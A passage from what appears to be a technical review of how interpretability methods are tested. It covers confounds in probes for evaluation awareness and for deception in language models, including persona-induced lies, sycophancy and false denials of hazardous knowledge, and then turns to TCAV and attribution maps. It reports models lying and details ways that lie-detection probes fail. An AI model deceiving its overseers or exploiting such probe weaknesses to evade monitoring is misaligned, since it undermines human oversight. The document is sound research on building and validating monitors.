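This is strong evidence that the standard probe relies mainly on format, but the percentages may understate the effect of context because they only show which side of the threshold each prompt falls on. The probe could score every benchmark question higher than every rewritten message and still classify nearly all of both as evaluation. An AUROC for those two kinds of prompt would show whether it does.

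The labels are a more basic problem because they record where a prompt came from, which the model may be unable to tell. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue contains little or nothing to suggest a test, so even a probe that perfectly detected what the model believes about its situation might classify none of these lines as evaluation. When someone rewrites a user's question as a four-option question, the model could reasonably infer that it is being tested. The experiment cannot distinguish a probe that detects this inference from one that detects only the layout.

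This also casts doubt on the other probe's success. If nothing in the MuTual lines shows that they come from an evaluation, the probe must have recognised them by something else, such as their length or style. Devbunova used a random 80/20 split, so each source supplied both training and test prompts. A probe could therefore learn that MuTual lines count as evaluation and ShareGPT messages as deployment. Unless related prompts were kept together, a chat message could also be in the training set and its rewritten version in the test set. A grouped split that held out whole sources would address both concerns.

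The results on safety benchmarks are consistent with this explanation. Both probes classified all 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment. The second probe classified all the opening lines from MuTual as evaluation, even though they look like messages from real users, so a resemblance to such messages may not explain why the probes classified the harmful requests as deployment.

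A better crossed design would make the context visible in the text. For example, a chat message could mention that an examiner will grade the reply, and a student could paste in a multiple-choice question and ask for homework help. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) partly does this by placing the same task text inside several evaluation and deployment framings, and the exact wording of those framings mattered a great deal. Devbunova's results also come from only one model, but the confound is common in other studies because most benchmarks have a recognisable format.

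### Models that play mistaken characters

A system prompt can be as strong a confound as a benchmark's layout. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* examined this by having language models play 15 personas with false beliefs: five contemporary (such as a flat-earther), five fictional (such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books), and five historical (such as a medieval physician). Each persona was asked 77 to 135 yes-or-no questions that it would get wrong, such as whether the Moon landing was staged on a film set.

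Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 responses. A language model checked that the two answers clearly disagreed, and the first author then reviewed the pairs by hand.

The study counts a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if the persona would believe it. The researchers chose this definition because users receive the same misinformation either way. The definition doesn't require intent to mislead, so the results provide little evidence about strategic deception in the sense discussed earlier.

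In the original responses, the system prompt predicts the label perfectly, so the researchers also placed both answers to each question under the persona's prompt. A probe can then no longer succeed by recognising the prompt, but truth is now inversely related to likelihood and compliance. The honest answer is less likely than the false one, since a flat-earther would not normally say that the Earth is round, and it does not comply with the instruction to play a flat-earther.

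The researchers suspected that many probes rely on such properties, and they built three reversed-correlation sets to test for them individually:

- **Likelihood** (200 examples). The model plays a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer, and most of the answers so far have been wrong. In every pair, the model considers the next false answer more likely than the true one.
- **Persona belief** (200 examples). The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer contradicts her belief, and the false one matches it.
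- **Instruction compliance** (400 examples). The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in parentheses, while the wrong answer, 11, appears in square brackets. Other examples require parentheses, so the shape of the brackets does not reveal the label.

The researchers tested eight earlier probes, an adapted version of one of them, and a new probe of their own. The table shows the most informative results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a correct answer as more honest than a false one, averaged over the personas in the first three columns.

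| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the assistant prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney's "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.991 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Goldowsky-Dill's honesty instructions | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Cundy's paired replies | 0.906 | 0.986 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
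| Simple facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.976 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill's self-description | 0.196 | 0.090 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Cooney's probe reads the activations at the model's reply when it is asked whether it has just lied. Cundy's probe was trained on nearly 130,000 replies that either repeat or contradict information in the prompt. The self-description probe compares "yes" and "no" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?".

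### What a score below 0.5 means here

Cundy's probe has an AUROC of 0.032 for compliance, so in about 97% of pairs it gives the false, correctly formatted answer a higher honesty score than the true, badly formatted one. With 200 answers of each kind, the AUROC of an uninformative score would have a standard error of about 0.03, so chance can't explain such a low value. In the notation above, *b* is larger than *a*, but the probe may still be sensitive to truth.

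The self-description probe seems to be an exception only because it is inverted, scoring 0.196 on the original responses and 0.956 for compliance. Flipping its sign changes these scores to 0.804 and 0.044, much like those of the other probes. A probe with the wrong sign can therefore appear to pass a reversed test, which is another reason to report coinciding and opposing data together.

The persona data make this possible because two columns compare the same pair of answers, with both answers in a column sharing a prompt. Under the assistant prompt, the honest answer is also the expected and compliant one, so the separation reflects *a* + *b*, where *b* is the combined effect of everything that changing the prompt reverses. Under the persona prompt, the separation reflects *a* − *b*.

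If the scores of honest and false answers are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC corresponds to a difference in means of √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For Cooney's probe, the two differences are about 3.3 and −0.6, so *a* is about 1.4 and *b* about 2.0. For the new probe, both are about 2.8, so *a* is about 2.8 and *b* is close to zero. These are rough estimates, because the reported AUROCs are averages over personas and the spread may differ between prompts.

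The comparison also helps to rule out the possibility that the probes failed simply because an answer was placed under a prompt that did not produce it. One of the two answers is mismatched in this way under the assistant prompt too, yet seven of the nine earlier probes, counting the adapted version, did better under that prompt than under the persona prompt.

### A probe trained on opposing data

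The new probe started from the simple-facts probe in the table, which was trained on true and false statements, some of them negated, about cities and Spanish words. The researchers added statements about chemical symbols and "forced-opposite" questions. In one of these questions, the model is told to answer "no" to everything and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers and label "yes" as honest. The model assigns more than 99% of the probability to the false, compliant answer, so the true answer is neither the compliant nor the likely one.

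The probe's perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are unsurprising because the researchers deliberately built both confounds into the training data. The scores show that the training worked as intended on simple facts and arithmetic. The training data did not include cases where the truth conflicts with a persona's belief, but several earlier probes also scored close to 1 on that test.

The results on personas are stronger evidence, because the answers are free-form sentences on subjects far removed from the training data. The new probe's AUROC was at least 0.900 on all three models, whether each answer had its own prompt or both answers shared the persona prompt. No earlier probe did this well. On Llama, the new probe also performed about equally well under the assistant and persona prompts, so it did not just learn to treat disobedient answers as honest.

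The researchers also made the changes one at a time in an ablation, and the results suggest that not all of the improvement came from the opposing data. They started with the original facts probe on Llama and moved the reading position from the end of the statement to a marker that closes the model's turn, which raised the AUROC under the persona prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. The chat format lowered it slightly to 0.885, and a version with forced-opposite questions but no added element statements reached 0.975. But for compliance, the reading position and chat format hardly helped, and the forced-opposite questions raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000.

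They may also have mattered more for personas in other models. On Gemma 4, the facts probe in chat format had an AUROC of 0.215 under the persona prompt, compared with 0.988 for the new probe.

The persona data were not entirely independent of the new probe, though. The researchers designed the probe after studying why others failed on these personas, and the shared persona prompt sets truth against compliance and likelihood, as the new training questions do. A kind of lie not used in the design would be a stricter test. The probe's weakest results were for fictional personas, with an AUROC as low as 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3. One of the wizard's questions is whether a winged horse is a living animal, and its label depends on ignoring the fictional world that the prompt sets up.

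### Passing all three tests and still failing

On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe almost perfectly separated true from false answers in all three reversed-correlation sets, with AUROCs of 1.000 for likelihood and persona belief and 0.990 for compliance. Its AUROC was also 1.000 when each persona answer had its own prompt, but only 0.171 when both answers were under the persona prompt.

None of the three confounds outweighed truth on its own in these tests, but something in the persona data did. The researchers conclude that other confounds probably remain to be identified. One plausible candidate is whether the statement would be sincere coming from the persona. If a committed flat-earther says the Earth is flat and is then asked "Did you lie?", the in-character answer is no. The persona-belief set was meant to test something similar, but Nora's prompt gives her only one odd belief and explicitly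 leaves her free to contradict it, which may be too weak to make the model adopt her point of view.

The failure could also come from known confounds acting together. Suppose truth contributes 3 points to a score, and likelihood, persona belief and compliance contribute 2 points each. Reversing one confound would give 3 − 2 = 1, so the probe would pass each individual test, but reversing all three would give 3 − 6 = −3. Another possibility is that disobeying an instruction to play a character affects the activations quite differently from disobeying the compliance set's instructions about brackets. Testing every combination of truth and the three confounds in otherwise similar questions would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe still ranked true answers above false ones with all three confounds reversed, the case for an unidentified confound would be much stronger.

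### Does each kind of lie need its own probe?

Other studies from 2026 also found that a deception probe can succeed on one kind of lie and fail on another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a standard probe on ten datasets using Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 for lies about facts under pressure to 0.984 for a game in which the model has to convince a user of something false. They also trained 16 probes with instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration. Choosing the best of these for each dataset gave an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.689 for the standard probe.

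Some of that gain comes from choosing the best of 16 probes on the test data. For a dataset of about 200 examples, this could add up to about 0.07 if the probes' errors were independent, and less if they were correlated. This effect can't explain the largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697. When the researchers selected a probe on half of each dataset, it ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, versus 6% by chance. On examples they generated for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

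Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is heterogeneous and that organisations should train probes for the kinds that most worry them. Another possibility is that the datasets contain different confounds. If so, the best probe for each dataset may perform well partly because it benefits from that dataset's confound.

These explanations can be hard to distinguish, as a disagreement over one dataset in Liars' Bench shows. In this dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. On a Mistral model's denials, the probes' AUROCs were mostly between 0.12 and 0.19. They suggest that the model's representation of a direct fabrication is inverted when the model falsely denies hazardous knowledge.

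Figures in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) suggest a simpler explanation. A probe could be strongly inverted on this dataset merely because it associates "I don't know" with honesty. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. A probe that treats such denials as honest would score 1 − 0.916 = 0.084, and a published probe for Llama scored about 0.12.

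To control for this, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies with the same exact wording, "I do not know the answer." The sentence was a lie in 78 replies and true in 112. They tested several directions built by having the model play honest and deceptive characters. The main ones had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, but 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733 on the same replies.

They also built a direction for knowledge. They had an AI assistant write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then placed the same denials after every question so that the wording of the reply could not contribute to the difference. On the identical denials from Llama, this direction had an AUROC of 0.793. Its AUROC also exceeded the range for random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies.

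These results support the idea that some models represent whether they know an answer even while denying it. But the lies and honest denials were answers to different questions. In the data used to build the direction, a text classifier distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions 95% of the time, so part of the result may come from the questions' topic or form.

Instructions can create a similar confound. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to tell with spontaneous lies, which it told because the situation gave it an incentive. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained and tested on spontaneous lies. The gap was much larger when probes also had to identify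 the type of lie. A probe trained on instructed lies recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, which would force a probe to learn something more general, or that their noisier labels may have made it less likely to rely on features of the setting. Another explanation follows from the additive model. In the instructed data, the instruction coincides with the lie, so a probe can learn to detect either. When the instruction is absent, only the probe's response to the lie remains. A probe trained on spontaneous lies cannot learn to detect the instruction. Testing this explanation would require examples in which the model tells the truth despite an instruction to lie.

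A model may have a general representation of lying even if probes transfer poorly between kinds of lie. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and ethics. The probes transferred well between these kinds but scored only about 0.55 on two other datasets. One contained sycophantic lies, where the model changed its answer to agree with the user. Each lie was paired with an honest answer to the same question, asked by the same fictional user, who this time favoured a different option. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each.

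This shows that one set of weights can work for all these datasets. But with 8,192 entries per activation list, the probe could be combining several cues that each work for only some of the data, rather than detecting a single property. A better test of generality would be to leave one kind of lie out of the joint training and then test the probe on it.

The other dataset where transfer failed, "expectation-inverted", raises a question about the labels. Its prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues label a *true* statement as a lie in this dataset because it violates what the user expects. A perfect detector of factual truth would therefore have an AUROC of 0 on it. The probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth.

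*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gives nearly the same situation the opposite label. In its forced-opposite questions, a correct answer counts as honest even though the prompt demanded a false one. Because the two studies define lying differently, a probe that succeeds on one dataset may fail on the other even if it doesn't rely on a confound.

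## How are concept vectors and feature attributions tested on independent data?

Most of the tests so far check whether a score detects a concept. Researchers often also want to claim that the concept affects the network's output, for example that an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. To support this, they either measure how the output responds to a small movement along a concept vector or compute attribution scores for the parts of an image. Both methods depend on the choice of examples and are hard to check because nobody knows in advance what the classifier relies on.

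### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a popular method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A researcher who wants to know whether stripes matter for the class "zebra" takes four steps:

1. Collect a positive set of striped images and a comparison set of random images. The positive set can be small, and Kim and colleagues used 30 images for some concepts.
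2. Run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to separate their activations at a chosen layer. The concept vector *v* is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped images.
3. For each zebra image, work out whether a small step along *v* would raise the network's output for "zebra".
4. Report the share of zebra images for which it would. This is the TCAV score.

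Let *f* be the function that computes the zebra output from the layer's activations *h*. For an image *x*, the effect of a small step is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*f*(*h*(*x*)) · *v*,

where the gradient ∇*f* lists how fast the output changes with each entry of *h*. Suppose that *h* has two entries and *v* = (0.8, 0.6). An image with the gradient (2, −1) has *S* = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the step raises the output. An image with the gradient (1, −2) has *S* = 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the step lowers it. If three quarters of the zebra images resemble the first and the rest resemble the second, the TCAV score is 0.75. Only the sign of *S* counts, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra image gets a perfect score of 1.

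The striped images and the zebra images should come from separate sources. An image search for "stripes" may well return zebras, and if enough of them are among the striped images, *v* would partly point towards "zebra". The score would then be high whether or not the network relies on stripes.

Sorting new images by their similarity to a concept vector can show what else the vector represents. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, so the vector probably reflected business clothing as well as the job.

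### A test that meaningless concepts can pass

Any positive set produces a vector, even random images, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random comparison set each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They report that this removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for zebras.

However, the positive set usually stays the same in every run, so the test measures how much the score varies with the random examples. It doesn't show whether another researcher's striped images would give the same result.

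An idealised example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the "concept" is a set of 50 random images, each comparison set contains another 50, and *v* is the difference of means. Suppose all zebra images also have the same gradient, so each run scores either 0 or 1. The mean of the 50 "concept" images will by chance lie above or below average along that gradient. If it is higher than the means of 80% of the possible comparison sets, about 80% of the runs will score 1, and the average score will be about 0.8.

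Across all possible choices of 50 "concept" images, this average is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, its standard error is at most 0.022, so the t-test rejects 0.5 unless the average is very close to it. About 90% of these meaningless concepts would be significant, even at the 2.5% threshold that Kim and colleagues use to allow for testing two hypotheses. Real gradients vary between images, which makes the scores less extreme, but a fixed positive set still pushes every run in the same direction.

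Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found a similar problem in practice. They tested texture concepts on great white sharks and colour concepts on aprons, two ImageNet classes that seemed unrelated to those concepts. With the t-test, the concepts were significant in 100% of cases. When they instead used a permutation test, which shuffled the labels of the concept images, false positives occurred in 13% of cases for sharks and 5% for aprons, or 0% for both after a correction for multiple testing.

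The permutation test is better because it compares the score with the full range of scores that meaningless vectors produce. However, a rate of 0% doesn't show that the test can still detect real concepts. The choice of unrelated classes also rests on intuition. ImageNet has a separate class for tiger sharks, so a network could use stripes as evidence against a great white.

### How many random examples?

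In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) kept the concept examples fixed and proved, under some technical conditions, that the variance in a vector due to the random examples falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Experiments with images, text, tables and combined image-text models were consistent with this for *N* between 10 and 300.

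The variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as *N* grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mostly to images with *S* close to zero, because a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of *S*. Suppose that out of 100 zebra images, 60 always have a positive *S*, 20 always have a negative one, and 20 very similar images have an *S* of almost zero. If the signs for those last 20 flip together, the score will be 0.6 in some runs and 0.8 in others, even with a large *N*.

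They recommend using the difference of means and as many random examples as possible to get a stable vector. To get a stable score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the results, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

Neither remedy reduces the uncertainty that comes from the positive set. For a difference of means, the total variance of the vector is

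*V*₊/*n* + *V*₋/*N*,

where *n* is the number of concept examples, and *V*₊ and *V*₋ are the variances within the two sets, summed over all entries of *h*. With 50 concept examples, 300 random ones and equal variances, the two terms are in the ratio 0.0200 to 0.0033. Repeated runs with the same positive set reveal only the second term, which is about 14% of the total. Increasing *N* makes the runs agree more closely while the larger source of error stays the same.

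Resampling the concept images would show how much a concept vector varies with the choice of images, but only within one source. Tětková and colleagues found that vectors changed far more when the concept images came from a different collection than when the random images changed. A researcher who claims that stripes matter should therefore repeat the test with striped images that somebody else collected.

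### Layers, related concepts and location

A stable score can still be misleading. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines three reasons for this, partly with an artificial dataset called Elements. Each image contains several shapes that vary in colour, texture, size and position. The researchers define the classes, such as images that contain a striped triangle, so they know which properties an accurate network needs to detect.

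The first problem is that a concept's influence can change direction between layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although linear classifiers could detect the shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Nicolson and colleagues scored consistency from 0, where the layers are evenly split between positive and negative influence, to 1, where the direction is the same at every layer. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet. However, 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the ImageNet scores were 0.5 or less, meaning the influence at a quarter or more of the layers was in the opposite direction to the rest. They recommend testing several layers. Reporting all of them also stops a researcher from choosing the layer that gives the expected answer.

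A vector can also be *entangled* with a related concept. Colours and shapes were independent in one version of Elements, but in another, triangles were the only red shapes. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" were more similar in the second version, and "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape.

Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, which they think makes it unlikely to have used colour. But in this dataset, a red shape is always a triangle, so red is evidence for the class. The network could give a slightly higher output for red triangles and still classify every image correctly. Recolouring a triangle and measuring the change in output would show whether it does. Either way, comparing the vectors for related concepts,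 as Nicolson and colleagues recommend, is an easy way to discover that two concepts are hard to tell apart.

The third problem is that a concept vector may depend on where the concept appears in the training images. If every positive image has stripes on the left, the vector may represent stripes on the left instead of stripes in general. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors trained on left-hand stripes had high TCAV scores, while the scores of vectors trained on right-hand stripes often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. Because activations in convolutional networks preserve position, a researcher can plot the vector's size at each position to see which parts of the image it depends on.

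### When the comparison set changes the concept

Nicolson and colleagues then applied their recommendations to a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or not. The clinical concepts included regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels). With random comparison images, the classifiers for these concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate, where chance is 50%. Using comparison images without the feature raised accuracy to between 60 and 75%.

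The new vectors had a different problem, in that the one for regular vascular structures was most similar to the one for irregular vascular structures (cosine similarity 0.11). Its similarity to every other concept's vector was zero or negative. Nicolson and colleagues suggest this happened because the two concepts shared a comparison set.

Geometry supports this explanation. Suppose the average activations for regular, irregular and absent structures are equally far apart, so they form an equilateral triangle. The difference-of-means vectors from "absent" to "regular" and from "absent" to "irregular" are two sides of the triangle, 60° apart. Their cosine similarity is therefore 0.5, even though regular structures are no closer to irregular ones than to absent ones. The vectors are similar because both reflect the presence of vascular structures. To isolate irregularity, a researcher could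 compare irregular structures directly with regular ones, which gives what Kim and colleagues call a relative concept vector.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical vectors can give meaningful TCAV scores. Yet irregular features scored high for melanoma with both comparison sets, as a dermatologist would expect, so agreement with medical knowledge would have been a poor reason to trust the vectors.

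### Roman law as a negative control

Using a concept that cannot be relevant is a more direct check. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to networks that are supposed to explain their own predictions. A *concept bottleneck model* first scores an image on a list of named concepts, then predicts its class using only those scores. If it classifies an image as a zebra mainly because of a high score for "stripes", that score seems to explain the prediction.

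Tapli and colleagues replaced the relevant concepts with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes", or with 2,500 random strings of letters. Some models still correctly classified over 85% of images from 100 ImageNet classes.

When both stages are linear, the concept scores are *W*₁*h* and the class scores are *W*₂*W*₁*h*, so the model is equivalent to one linear classifier with weights *W*₂*W*₁. If two meaningless concepts have the scores *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₁ − *h*₂, the second stage can average them to recover *h*₁ exactly. With enough concepts, it can recover nearly all the information in the activations that is needed for classification, whatever the concepts are called.

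Tapli and colleagues then added a non-linear step to the first stage. Replacing the relevant concepts with random strings now lowered accuracy by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts mattered more than before. But accuracy with relevant concepts was 85.5%, so the model must still have classified about 60% of images correctly with random strings, compared with 1% by guessing. Similarity to thousands of random strings evidently carries a lot of information about an image. High accuracy with relevant concepts is therefore weak evidence that the model uses their meaning, even in the non-linear version.

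They also propose a way to check a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts that match it best, convert their scores into proportions, and compute the entropy, which is low if a few concepts dominate and at most ln 100 ≈ 4.61. On the ImageNet classes, the average was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On a dataset of bird species, the averages were much closer together, at 4.31, 4.49 and 4.55, even though people had annotated the relevant concepts. The measure can be used to reject a clearly unsuitable list, but it doesn't test whether a trained model relies on the concepts in a good one.

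### Maps that highlight the expected object

Attribution maps raise a similar problem, because a map can match what people expect without showing what the network uses. A common evaluation, the pointing game, checks whether a map's highest values fall inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. *AttributionLab* (2023) explains why this invites confirmation bias. If the network uses something other than the object, a map that highlights the object is wrong but still passes. The network may also use the object while the map highlights something else.

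The earlier example of a boat classifier gives four possible cases.

| | Map highlights the hull | Map highlights the water |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the hull | Accurate map, passes | Inaccurate map, fails |
| Network uses the water | Inaccurate map, passes | Accurate map, fails |

Suppose the network uses the hull in a fraction *q* of images, and the attribution method correctly identifies what the network used with probability *r*, whether or not that was the hull. The share of maps that pass is then *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). With *q* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.9, this is 0.58. Swapping the two values gives the same result, so the pass rate cannot show whether failures come mainly from the network or from the attribution method.

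Agreement with human-drawn regions therefore measures how plausible the maps are to people. It can still help with debugging, as *AttributionLab* notes. If the map for a boat image highlights the water, that is a good reason to test the classifier on boats on dry land.

Showing only the maps that highlight the expected object makes the evidence circular. If the object fills 40% of each image, a method that picks points at random will land on it in about 40 of 100 images. A researcher could then publish eight of those 40 maps as convincing examples, even though the method ignores the network. Choosing the images before computing any maps would prevent this, as would reporting the results for all 100. The share of images where the method lands on the object also needs to be compared with a baseline, such as always pointing at the centre, which may do quite well because photographers tend to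 put the object near there.

### Planting a feature that the model must use

To test whether an attribution is correct, researchers need a network that they know relies on a particular feature. They can get one by changing the training data. For example, they can assign the labels "A" and "B" to photographs at random, then add a small mark to every photograph labelled "A". Only the mark predicts the label of a new photograph, so any network that scores above 50% on new photographs must be using it. If an attribution method highlights other parts of the marked photographs, its attribution is wrong.

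Zhou, Booth and colleagues (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021) developed a procedure for modifying datasets to create this kind of known answer. They found several deficiencies in three common methods, including saliency maps and attention weights, and recommend testing new methods this way before relying on them.

Researchers can also control which of two networks relies more on a feature. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, inserted objects into photographs of scenes and varied how often the objects appeared, which changed how useful they were for predicting the label. A good attribution method should give an object more importance in the network that relies on it more. Yang and Kim tested seven methods and found that some were more likely than others to give higher attributions to less important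 features.

### Captions that a network may ignore

A network may not use an added predictive feature if the original image also predicts the label. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. For one network, the caption always named the right class, while for the others, a random word replaced the class name in some or all images. To estimate what each network had learned, they measured its accuracy on images without captions.

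For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, even when the caption was always correct. For cucumbers, the balance changed with the reliability of the captions. The TCAV scores followed both patterns closely. This result is encouraging, but it covers only a few networks and classes, and the measure of what the networks used is approximate. All the training images had captions, so accuracy on images without captions could fall partly because such images were unfamiliar.

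Kim and colleagues also showed saliency maps from two of the networks to 50 people, who rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. Each person did six tasks, covering three classes and two types of map. Their ratings gave the right answer only 52% of the time, where chance was 50%. If the 300 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so there is no sign that the maps helped. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment does not show whether the maps were inaccurate or people misread them, but either would be a problem for a researcher who relies on looking at maps.

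### Measuring the effect of a planted feature

Pfau and colleagues avoided the question of whether a network had learned a planted feature by editing images and measuring how its predictions changed. They used two datasets:

- **Clothing textures.** In the training data, T-shirts always had spiral patterns and other shirts always had zigzags. For testing, the researchers blended one pattern into another, for example by making a T-shirt's spirals 10% more like zigzags.
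- **Tissue contrast.** The researchers increased the contrast in training images of cancerous tissue, to imitate a difference between scanners. For testing, they changed an image's contrast by 3%, which people can hardly see.

They then compared TCAV with their own method, RCAV, which moves the activations a fixed distance along the concept vector instead of using the gradient. For each pair of images, they checked whether each method identified the image whose prediction was more sensitive to the edit, a test on which random guessing would score 50%.

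| Planted feature | RCAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing textures | 64% | 53% |
| Tissue contrast | 92% | 45% |

TCAV did no better than chance at ranking individual images. This test is somewhat unfair, because Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to describe whole classes, and a class average can be accurate even if the values for individual images are noisy. The result is still a good reason not to use TCAV to explain a single prediction.

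### Do results on planted features carry over to natural ones?

Planted features are usually simpler than the concepts researchers care about. A mark or a change in contrast looks much the same in every image, while skin lesions can be irregular in many ways. In the melanoma study, classifiers for possible confounds such as dark corners and rulers were 80 to 90% accurate, compared with 60 to 75% for clinical concepts. A method that reliably finds a planted ruler could therefore fail to find irregular blood vessels.

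Pfau and colleagues' results also suggest caution. RCAV did much better on one planted feature, contrast, than on another, textures, so its performance on either is not a good estimate of its performance on a natural feature.

Choosing test images also involves a trade-off between realism and certainty. Pfau and colleagues criticise earlier datasets for unrealistic combinations, such as a backpack floating in a bamboo forest. Nicolson and colleagues instead chose simple artificial shapes, because it is hard to establish which concepts a network relies on in real photographs, or how similar those concepts are. Editing real images, as Pfau and colleagues did with contrast, is a reasonable compromise when the edit changes only one property.

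Failure on a planted feature is more informative than success. If a method cannot find a simple feature that the network certainly uses, there is little reason to trust it on a subtle one. Success shows that the method can work, but to estimate how often it works on a natural concept, a researcher would need to plant features of similar subtlety or edit the concept directly.

### Attributing a probe's score

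*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with attribution by tracing which internal features of a language model contribute to a probe's score. Earlier work of this kind had usually traced contributions to the next word. The paper uses a transcoder, which is much like a sparse autoencoder but approximates the output of part of a layer.

If a feature has activation *α* and adds *α*φ to the activations that the probe reads, it adds *α*(φ·*w*) to the probe's score, where *w* is the probe's weight vector. Features in earlier layers also contribute indirectly, through later layers. Palit and colleagues hold the non-linear parts of the model fixed while tracing these paths, so that the contributions can be summed.

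Any confound in the probe's training data carries over into these attributions. Suppose *w* = *c* + *k*, where *c* comes from the concept and *k* from a confound. The feature's contribution is then *α*(φ·*c*) + *α*(φ·*k*), and a feature that responds only to the confound can have the largest attribution. An attribution that is accurate for the probe can therefore still be misleading about the concept.

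Palit and colleagues' probe for reasoning may partly detect questions that compare two options, which are common in HotpotQA. The probe's positive examples came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and its negative examples came from TriviaQA, whose questions require recalling one. The researchers considered sentence structure controlled because both sets consist of general-knowledge questions. But one feature that responds to such comparisons, for example "formal or casual", appeared in the attributions for 71 reasoning prompts and no recall prompts.

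Palit and colleagues' toxicity probe raises a similar doubt, because it could do well by detecting rude words. They trained it on matched pairs, each with a toxic sentence and a polite version on the same topic, and argue that it must therefore detect an intent to harm. But the pairs controlled only the topic, not the vocabulary. Two of the probe's most important features were in the first layer and responded to insults and swear words.

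Palit and colleagues also tested features by removing them. In Gemma-2-2B, removing features that contributed only to the toxicity score lowered it from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the predicted next word. Removing features that contributed only to the next word changed that word in 92 to 100% of cases, depending on the concept, and barely affected the probe scores. Palit and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the model represents concepts and produces words through separate mechanisms.

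The researchers chose each group of features for its estimated effect on one outcome and not the other, which guarantees part of this result. The experiment is still evidence that the estimates are fairly accurate, at least in Gemma. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness score left that score almost unchanged. But even a perfect result would not show that a probe detects its intended concept, because removing the features behind a genre probe's score would lower that score too.

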